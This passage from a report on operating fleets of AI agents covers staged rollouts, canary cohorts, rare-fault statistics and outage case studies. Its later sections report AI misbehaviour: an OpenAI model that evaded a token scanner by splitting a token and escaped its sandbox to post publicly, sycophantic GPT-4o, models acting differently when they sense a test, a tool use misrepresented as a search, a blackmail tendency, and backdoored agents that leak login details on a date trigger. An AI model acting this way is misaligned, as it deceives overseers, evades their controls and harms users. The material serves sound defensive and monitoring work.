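Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so it goes beyond configuration, but it costs far less than building a new model. It can also change behavior that prompts barely affect. The book-review experiment by Wu and colleagues included three models from the same base. The share of books with extremely positive reviews was 5.9% for the original Llama 2, 44.7% for a fine-tuned variant called Vicuna and 82.1% for the chat version.

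Variants of one base model may therefore differ in failures triggered by tendencies that depend on later training, such as a tendency to praise or to refuse. They are less likely to differ when the base model never learned a fact or learned it wrongly. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models with the same base architecture agree more in their errors.

### Testing every variant

Rewording a prompt or adding a tool can change an agent's behaviour, whereas random padding in memory doesn't change the behaviour of a correct program. The operator therefore has to test each configuration as if it were a new agent. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the agent program can reverse which of two models performs better, so good results with one combination may not carry over to another.

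Some variants will be worse. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a model called Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one agent program than in the other two. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised a coding agent's score by 5.6 points and new tools by 3.3, but a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3.

The number of tests grows quickly because the choices multiply. Three prompts, three sets of tools and two memory arrangements make 18 configurations. An operator needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that one configuration fails less than 1% of the time, or about 5,400 runs for all 18. Dividing 300 runs among the 18 would give each about 17, too few to rule out even a 10% failure rate. A few configurations with different tools or sources are therefore a better use of testing than many rewordings of one prompt.

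## How staged rollout limits the reach of a bad update

An operator will still have to change configurations it has tested, because developers release new models and staff rewrite prompts. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large online services, reports that most incidents at the company begin with a change to code or configuration. With a staged rollout, the operator can stop a bad change while only a few agents have received it.

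### From internal use to the whole fleet

Suppose a company wants to move its thousand invoice agents to a new model. Before starting, it chooses which health signals to watch and how bad each one must get to stop the rollout. Good candidates are the share of invoices a person has to correct, failed tool calls, and attempts to use forbidden tools. If the company set the limits afterwards, it would be tempted to explain away a bad result. Google recommends no more than about a dozen signals and warns that frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore the check or switch it off.

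The company's own staff use the new version first, on work they can check themselves. A small group of agents, called the canary cohort, receives it next, so that faults show there before they spread. Here the cohort could be ten agents picked at random. The company compares their results with those of the 990 agents still on the old version, over the same hours. Comparing the ten with their own results from the week before would be less reliable, since the invoices may have changed as well as the model.

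Soak time is how long a change runs at one stage before it moves to the next. If each agent handles 20 invoices an hour, the ten agents process 200 in an hour and 4,800 in a day. A fault that affects one invoice in a thousand has an 18% chance of appearing in the first hour and 99% within a day. Google adds that a canary should last at least as long as one complete unit of work. For agents with long tasks, a six-hour canary cannot show that an agent forgets its instructions on the third day.

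If the signals stay within their limits, the company might expand the rollout to 50 agents, then 250, then all 1,000, with a soak time at each stage to watch for problems. The first stage can reveal only large faults. Spotify describes a 1% canary, which usually lasts a few hours to a day, as a check for problems such as a fivefold rise in crashes. The larger groups give the company enough data to notice a small rise in errors.

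When a signal crosses its limit, software stops the rollout and returns the affected agents to the previous version. It should do this without waiting for anyone to diagnose the fault. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

### How much harm a bad update does before it stops

A simple estimate of the harm is:

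harm before the stop = share exposed × failure rate × time to detection

Multiplying this by the fleet's normal output gives the number of failed tasks. The thousand agents process 20,000 invoices an hour. If an update makes them mishandle 5% of invoices, and the company needs two hours to notice and stop it, the harm at each stage is:

| Stage | Agents exposed | Invoices mishandled in two hours |
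|---|---|---|
| 1% canary cohort | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 100 |
| 25% | 250 | 500 |
| Release to all | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The table assumes that detection takes equally long at every stage, but a small cohort produces evidence more slowly. If the alarm goes off after 20 mishandled invoices, the whole fleet will reach that number in just over a minute and the canary cohort in two hours. If the company could stop the update instantly, both releases would do the same harm. The canary release does less harm because its cohort mishandles fewer invoices between the alarm and the stop. If rolling back takes another hour, the total is 1,020 mishandled invoices for a full release and 30 for a canary release. The canary release therefore cuts the harm by a factor of 34, rather than the 100 that equal detection times would give.

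The company also has to measure the canary cohort separately. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall error rate is then only 1%, which staff could easily mistake for ordinary noise.

Canaries do not always improve results. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage canary for conventional prediction models on 13 streams of changing data. When retraining required few resources, removing the canary and the rollback improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. However, the score weighted every wrong prediction equally, so preventing many failures at once earned no extra credit. That suits an operator whose harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, but it undervalues the canary for an operator whose harm grows faster than that.

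### The file that skipped CrowdStrike's stages

A staged rollout protects a fleet only from changes that go through the stages. CrowdStrike's security software includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the sensor went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to all customers, who could keep any part of their fleet one or two versions behind. Content files, which the sensor used to recognize new attacks, went out without stages after passing automated checks.

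On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update began to crash Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines. If the update had reached only 1% of those machines before the company withdrew it, it would have crashed about 85,000.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the sensor. A new type of content could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. All earlier content of this type accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

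The faulty sensor had gone through every stage in February without showing a problem. Nearly five months later, a content file that was not staged delivered the trigger to everyone. Staying a version or two behind probably gave customers little protection, because every sensor version since February had the fault and the option to stay behind did not cover content files.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. By 29 July, ten days after the incident, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content files to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files.

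### Cloudflare's instant configuration changes

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. Its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new code went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free accounts. Software automatically reversed the release if it detected a problem. Configuration changes, however, skipped these steps and spread across the network within seconds.

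On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to Cloudflare's machine-learning system for identifying bots caused widespread failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, staff hurriedly changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and the change cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare was trying to stay ahead of attackers in both cases, but it later concluded that such speed is rarely necessary.

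The outages also made the repairs harder. Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed, and in November some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a service that was down. Agent operators could make the same mistake if they let a fleet run the system meant to stop it.

Cloudflare finished its repair programme in spring 2026. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with continuous health checks and automatic rollback. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last one that worked. Cloudflare also updates the least critical customer groups first and the most critical ones more slowly. Releases are still frequent, with one system going through more than 50 in seven days.

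### All the ways an agent can change

Both companies released code carefully but quickly pushed out what they regarded as data or settings. An operator of agents could easily do the same by staging new models but not new system prompts (the agents' standing instructions). A small change to the instructions can make normally safe models act unsafely, as it did in *History Anchors*. If a thousand agents load the same system prompt, one edit can reach all of them within seconds.

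| What changes | How it can reach every agent at once | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | All agents load one shared file | Keep numbered versions and assign them by cohort |
| Tool definition | One server describes the tool to every agent | Offer the old and new definitions side by side |
| Shared memory | All agents read a new entry | Give the canary cohort a separate copy |
| The model behind a name | The developer replaces it without notice | Request a fixed version and move cohorts to the next one in turn |

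Silent model swaps are the hardest of these to stage, because an operator cannot hold back a change it doesn't know about. If the developer offers no fixed version, the operator can run the same test tasks every day and watch for a sudden change in the results. This will reveal some swaps, but only after they have reached the fleet.

A developer's staged release does not solve the operator's problem either. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that in June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Any of those partners could still have moved its entire fleet to the new model in one afternoon.

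Shared memory can also spoil the comparison between old and new versions. If the canary agents save a wrong account number in memory that all thousand agents read, the 990 on the old version will start to pay the wrong account too. Both groups then get worse, so the difference between them may stay small. Google therefore recommends checking performance against fixed limits as well as comparing the two groups. It also advises keeping each piece of work within one group from start to finish.

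Some agents rewrite their own prompts or memories as they learn. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes treating each such change as a new version that must pass tests and then a canary. The agent is not allowed to alter itself during the canary, because otherwise the version in use would no longer be the one that passed.

Lonkar also compares every new version with a fixed older one, to catch slow decline. If each update is allowed to score one point lower than the last, the tenth could score ten points lower than the original. Comparing all ten with the original limits the total loss to one point, apart from measurement error. Replacing the fixed version requires a separate test, so the permitted losses can't add up unnoticed.

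A small canary cohort gives less protection if each agent in it can do great damage. Lonkar therefore suggests limiting the new version's tools, data and number of actions. An agent that only summarises documents can take a small share of live work, while one that pays invoices might first run in shadow mode, in which the company records its decisions but doesn't carry them out. Rollback can restore an agent's old prompt, and its old memory if the operator kept a copy, but it can't recover money the agent has sent. Lonkar has tested only the statistics of this scheme, in a simulation, and hasn't tried the scheme on real agents.

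### What limited use revealed at OpenAI

Limited use can reveal failures that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company let some of its staff use it under monitoring. The model was much more persistent than its predecessors, which usually stopped when they met a restriction. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token, so the model got past the scanner by splitting the token in two and reassembling it later.

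OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. It also made the model's work easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

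This is good evidence that a small, monitored stage can reveal faults that tests miss. It doesn't show how much harm the stage prevented, because OpenAI did not publish the number of users or failures. The pause also did not undo all the effects of the model's earlier actions. In an internal evaluation, the model had broken out of its restricted environment to post a result publicly on GitHub, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it.

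In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a formal sequence in which a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The research stage needs protection too, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, before any rollout.

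The same report shows why detection alone is not enough. On 20 September a research agent got limited internet access through a fault in the network settings. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

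### Keeping some agents a version behind

A staged rollout normally ends with every agent on the new version, so a fault that went undetected at every stage can then affect the whole fleet. The operator can limit this by always keeping one cohort on an older version, as CrowdStrike's customers could with the sensor. Updating cohorts at different times gives the fleet a form of diversity without a second supplier.

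The invoice company could keep 200 of its thousand agents one version behind. When version 5 replaces version 4 on the other 800, the 200 move from version 3 to version 4. If releases are four weeks apart, version 5 runs on most of the fleet for four weeks before the last 200 agents receive it. If version 5 fails in that time, the 200 can keep working. They also show that version 4 still works with the company's current data and tools, which makes a rollback less risky. After the rollout has finished, they serve as a control group.

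Holding back 200 of the thousand agents gives modest protection if the other 800 all fail. With an exponent of 2 in Nardo's harm function, losing 800 agents does 64% of the harm of losing all thousand. A larger held-back cohort would reduce the harm further, but more of the fleet would miss the improvements in the new version.

A held-back cohort does not help with a flaw that both versions share. It also needs its own prompts, tool definitions and memory, or a bad change to one of these will affect both versions, as CrowdStrike's content file did. The older version may also be more dangerous. For example, an operator that held agents back on GPT-4.1 would have kept a tendency to blackmail that GPT-5.5 no longer showed in the same tests. Holding agents back also delays security fixes.

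An operator with two suppliers can get some of the same benefit by never updating both models at once. If an update breaks one model, the other half of the fleet still runs a version the operator knows well. Google strongly advises testing only one change at a time, because overlapping canaries make it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

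## Failures that a staged rollout misses

A staged rollout can limit the damage from a faulty update only if the fault occurs while few agents have the update and the operator notices it. Some faults are too rare to appear in a small cohort. Others require an event, a length of time or a number of agents that the early stages don't include, and some don't show up in the health signals.

### How many tasks it takes to see a rare fault

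Suppose a fault affects each task with probability p, independently of the others. One task escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n tasks all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each task independently has probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of missing the fault in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident of seeing it at least once, the operator needs that chance to be no more than 0.05. When p is small, this takes about 3/p tasks, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. For a fault that occurs in 1% of tasks, that is about 300 tasks.

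Now take a fleet that does 10 million tasks a day and a fault that affects one task in 10 million. The operator needs about 30 million tasks to be 95% confident of seeing it:

| Share of the fleet updated | Tasks a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 60 |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 12 |
| 100% | 10 million | 3 |

If a fault will occur about once a day across the fleet after the full release, a 1% canary that lasts a week has only a 7% chance of encountering it.

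Missing a rare fault often doesn't matter. One mishandled invoice a day among 10 million is a trivial loss, and failures scattered like this are not correlated. A rare fault is dangerous if a single occurrence can do great damage, such as deleting a shared archive, or if all the occurrences come at once. The 3/p rule doesn't cover the second case, because it holds only if the tasks during the rollout resemble the tasks afterwards.

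The estimate also assumes that the operator recognises the fault the first time it occurs. If the operator's checks catch a share d of failures, the cohort needs about 3/(p × d) tasks. If they catch one in ten, the 300 days become 3,000.

### Estimating faults too rare to observe

Some methods try to estimate how often a rare fault occurs without waiting for it to happen. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still have a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured that chance for each prompt in a small sample, then used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger sample.

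The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred gets a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the riskiest in a thousand once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. The chance that at least one of n prompts causes a failure is then:

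1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one. But they tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and only with later prompts from the same source as the sample. Measuring the chance of failure on a single prompt can also take hundreds of tries, which would be expensive for an agent whose tasks last hours.

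An operator or developer can also test a new model by replaying old work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases, removing the old model's last response and having the new model write a replacement. No user receives these replies, so a developer can replay far more conversations than it would risk on a canary. For misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing test prompts.

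The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most such large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

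The 3/p rule also applies to replay, however. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

An operator might instead try to make a model produce its rare failures on demand, to see what they look like. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing this, using a billion responses from a small model to check the results. No method both took little compute and matched the model's natural failures. Prompting the model to misbehave took little compute but produced examples unlike its natural failures. Training it on natural failures worked better, but someone first had to find those failures by ordinary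 sampling.

### Triggers that arrive after the rollout

The 3/p rule also applies to time. If a trigger arrives at random about once a year, a two-week rollout has a 4% chance of including it, and an operator would have to wait about three years to be 95% confident of seeing it. A larger cohort doesn't help, because the trigger reaches every agent at the same time.

Google Cloud had a failure of this kind in June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. Google released the new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so every region looked healthy. On 12 June, a policy change with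 blank fields spread to all regions within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

Google had built an emergency switch to turn off the new feature. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the feature off everywhere within 40. The switch shortened the outage but could not limit how far it spread, because every region had already crashed.

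One remedy is a feature flag, a setting that keeps a new feature off until staff turn it on for one part of the system at a time. Google said a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. The engineer Lorin Hochstein doubted this in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025). He compared the faulty code to a land mine and asked how a flag would have revealed a fault that nothing triggered for two weeks.

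Turning the feature on region by region would have confined the crash to the first region only if the policy change had already been in place. If Google had finished turning the feature on before the policy change arrived, every region would again have looked healthy during the rollout. An operator should therefore load the data that a new feature will use before turning the feature on.

A flag also adds a setting that someone can get wrong. Google Cloud (2025) reports that on 19 May, a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag in the system that runs customers' virtual machines. The resulting disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

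Google also promised to spread policy data in steps, with time to check each one. Staging the data that triggered the June crash would have contained the crash, even with the faulty code already everywhere. Hochstein asks what new problems could arise when regions hold different data. In a fleet of invoice agents, for example, half might apply a new spending limit while the other half still used the old one, so two identical invoices could get different decisions.

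Some shared services affect every version of a model. After a configuration change in February 2026, certain requests caused a safety filter used by all Gemini models to fail (Google Cloud, 2026). For nearly two hours, customers of every Gemini model on Google Cloud, from version 2.0 to 3.0, got more errors. An operator that had kept some agents on an older Gemini version would have seen more errors from those agents as well as from the ones on the newer version.

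Operators can test for triggers that they can't introduce in stages, such as the new year or a supplier's switch to a new invoice format. For example, they can give the canary agents invoices dated next January, forms with blank fields and expired passwords. These tests take little effort and would probably have caught the fault at Google, but they cover only the triggers somebody thought of.

### Faults that need time to build up

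In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. When a user returned to such a session, the software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, to save money. Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

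The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug reached users on 26 March, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the agent's reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers get.

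The other two changes made the diagnosis harder. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 16 April it told the agent to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Google advises testing one change at a time to prevent this kind of confusion.

Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable. A longer soak period gives more sessions time to go idle. Adding agents can't replace that time, because a thousand agents that each work for an hour complete a thousand hours of work without any of them running for more than an hour.

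An operator can shorten a long-session test by starting the agent with a month of saved memory, or by moving its clock forward to imitate idle time. The saved memory has to resemble what the new version would have built up itself, which is hard to arrange if the fault lies in how that version writes its memory. OpenAI's replay method has a similar gap, because it starts from real conversations, some of them long, but regenerates only the next response. It would therefore miss a fault that gets worse over several turns. Alternatively, the operator can restart agents before they have been running longer than any agent in its tests, if they can do their work without the lost memory.

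A better review before release might have avoided the wait. When Anthropic later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, it found the bug, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew which change to examine, though, and one success doesn't show how many such bugs a model would catch in ordinary use.

### Faults that the signals reward

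A fault can occur thousands of times during a canary release and still go undetected if the operator measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users on the new version with everyone else, the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24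 hours.

The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had also trained the model with a new reward based on the same kind of ratings. People often like agreement, so flattery could raise both the training reward and the test score. Testing on more users or for longer would probably have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

An invoice company would make the same mistake if it judged a new version by invoices processed per hour and complaints from suppliers, because an agent that approved everything would look excellent on both. The company needs at least one measure that the agent can't improve by pleasing people, such as whether a sample of payments matches the signed contracts.

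OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that testers' judgement about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the numbers look good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but not a kind of fault that nobody has identified yet. Finding those faults requires reviewing samples of the model's work without a fixed list of what to look for. Williams and colleagues used software to do this on replayed conversations, and found that it would have revealed the calculator trick before GPT-5.1's release. That was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the method would catch rarer faults.

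An operator can also monitor the right signal and miss a failure because the signal is too weak. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to write less and saw no decline. In a broader set of tests run later, scores on one test fell by 3%. Detecting such a small decline takes much more evidence than the 3/p rule suggests, because the operator has to detect it among failures that would have happened anyway. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 2,900 tasks from each version.

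### Faults that need most of the fleet

Some faults depend on how many agents have the new version. Suppose the thousand invoice agents process 20,000 invoices an hour and look up one record for each, in a database that can handle 32,000 lookups an hour. The new version makes two lookups per invoice. With 1% of agents updated, the database receives 20,200 lookups an hour, and with 25% it receives 25,000, so both stages pass. The full release raises the load to 40,000 lookups an hour, and the database fails for every agent, including any that the operator has held back.

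The company could have predicted this from ten agents by measuring lookups per invoice and multiplying by the size of the fleet. Faults in how agents deal with each other are harder to predict. For example, two agents on the new version might each wait for the other to act first, so neither finishes. If the fleet pairs agents at random and 1% have the update, only about one pair in 10,000 has two updated agents. At 25%, one pair in 16 does, and after the full release every pair does. If the fault needs three updated agents, a 1% cohort will produce only about one such group of three in a million.

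The operator can reduce this problem by having the canary agents work with each other, so that both agents in every pair are updated. This conflicts slightly with choosing the canary agents at random from across the fleet, and ten agents still can't reproduce what happens among a thousand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 influenced each other in large numbers, and a test with ten of them might never have shown that behavior.

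A system can work well until many of its parts act at once, as two cloud outages show. In June 2025, after Google had switched off the faulty feature, Service Control's servers in the larger regions restarted together and overloaded the database they shared. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. In October 2026, according to Google Cloud, a power failure shut down one of three zones in a UK region. Software moved work to the other two, where the sudden demand caused delays and errors. Neither outage involved an update to AI agents, so they do not show how often such failures would affect a fleet.

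Both also suggest that a rollback can cause new problems. Hochstein points out that a system behaves differently while it recovers, and that engineers can rarely test it in that state. If all thousand agents return to the old version in the same minute, they may overload the systems they connect to. If 200 held-back agents take over from the other 800, each must do five times its normal work. The operator can reduce these risks by restarting agents in groups and having them wait a random interval before retrying.

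### Models that recognise a test

The blackmail scenarios showed that some models behave better when they suspect a test, and models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

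Newer models may also recognise tests more often but mention it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An operator who searched the models' written reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

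Methods for reading a model's internal activity can't yet reliably detect when it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of these methods, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

Recognising a test can have little effect on a model's behaviour, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

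A model is less likely to mistake a canary deployment for a test, because the canary does real work. Replayed conversations are similarly hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of conventional tests. The operator can lose this advantage by giving the canary agents a cue that the rest of the fleet doesn't have, such as a file name containing "canary" or a notice about extra monitoring. A model that behaved well only under observation could then pass every stage and change its behaviour after the full release.

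### Hidden triggers

Someone can also deliberately plant a trigger in a model. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models that behaved helpfully until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then turned harmful. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that researchers call such models sleeper agents because the harmful behaviour lies dormant until the trigger appears.

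Newer work extends this from harmful text to harmful actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small agents that worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents sent the user's login details to an outside address while doing the requested work. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests, and under standard settings none of their replies mentioned it. Ordinary benchmarks did not distinguish them from clean agents with the same training.

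A model could have a hidden trigger that makes it leak passwords from 1 January. If an operator finished rolling it out in December, every stage would pass, and the whole fleet could begin leaking on that date. Keeping some agents on an older version would help only if that version didn't have the trigger. A model from another developer probably wouldn't have it, so mixing models would protect the fleet where staging would not.

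Setting the canary agents' clocks several years ahead would expose a date trigger if the date fell within that period, but not a trigger that relies on a secret phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but by the 3/p rule, 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%. It works best on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

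Another search method produces hints about what triggers a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The search returned phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. An operator who tested only those phrases would have seen nothing wrong, so a person has to follow up on the hints. Both methods need the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

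Operators can instead check agents' actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small, fast model screens every command before it runs. It passes the most suspicious commands to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every attempt to send out login details, but all the attempts used the same command, so it might do worse against varied attacks. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, which would mean about 350 false alarms an hour in a fleet that issues 20,000 commands in that time. But the monitor can stay on after the rollout ends, and operators don't have to guess the trigger to use it.

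## What diversity and slow rollout cost

An operator pays for mixed models and staged updates every year, but in most years these measures don't prevent enough losses to cover the expense. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely a mass failure is and how much harm it would do.

### One fleet in dollars

Suppose a fleet does a million tasks a year and each failed task costs $100. If the best model fails on 1% of tasks and an equal mix of three models fails on 2%, using the mix raises the annual cost of failures from $1 million to $2 million. The operator can't expect to recover the extra $1 million by combining the models' answers, since Chen found that combinations rarely beat the best model.

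Each model also has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that disables all its agents. Half of that chance, the common-cause share, comes from causes common to all three models. Losing the whole fleet costs $500 million.

If harm is proportional to the share of the fleet lost, the expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, with or without mixing. The operator would be paying $1 million a year only to reduce the variation in its losses.

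If harm grows with the square of the share, losing a third of the fleet costs a ninth of $500 million, or about $56 million. The expected loss for the mix is then roughly:

common causes: 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million

separate flaws: 3 × 0.5% × $56 million = $0.8 million

The mix's total of $3.3 million is $1.7 million less than the total with a single model. The cost of the extra errors reduces that saving to about $0.7 million a year.

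The table shows this net gain or loss, in millions of dollars a year, for other assumptions:

| Harm grows with | Common-cause share 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of the share lost | −4.2 | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| The share itself | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Its square | +2.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Its cube | +3.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

If harm grows with the square of a failure's size, the mix breaks even at a common-cause share of about 0.7. An operator can rarely tell whether the true share is 0.5 or 0.8, so it may not know whether the mix is worth the money. Even at a share of 0.5, the mix costs more than it saves if losing the whole fleet would cost less than about $300 million.

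The example assumes that the added models are as safe as the best one. If each of the two added models instead had a 2% chance of a disabling flaw, and the chance of a common cause stayed at 0.5%, the saving would drop from $1.7 million to about $0.5 million and the mix would lose money. This is a realistic concern because rates of misbehaviour differed widely between developers' models in 2026.

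If the two added models each fail on 2.5% of tasks, the operator gains most by keeping about 53% of the work on the best model and dividing the rest between the other two. That split yields a net gain of about $0.8 million, compared with about $0.7 million for an equal split. With 80% of the work on the best model, the net gain is still about $0.55 million, and the extra errors cost only $0.3 million.

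### Testing and tuning each model

The $0.7 million gain also has to cover the cost of running two more models, including testing their new versions. Suppose a new version fails on 2% of tasks instead of 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator needs about 2,300 checked tasks from each version. If paying a person to check a task costs $10, testing one new version costs $23,000. With four releases a year, testing costs $92,000 for one model and $276,000 for three, so the two extra models reduce the gain by $184,000.

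Engineers' time can cost more. Pan cites a team whose development time rose by 20–30% because it had to evaluate every prompt change on models from at least two suppliers. For a company that spends $2 million a year on these engineers, that would add $400,000 to $600,000 a year, or most of the gain. The figure is second-hand and Pan doesn't name the team, so it shows only that the cost can be large enough to change the decision.

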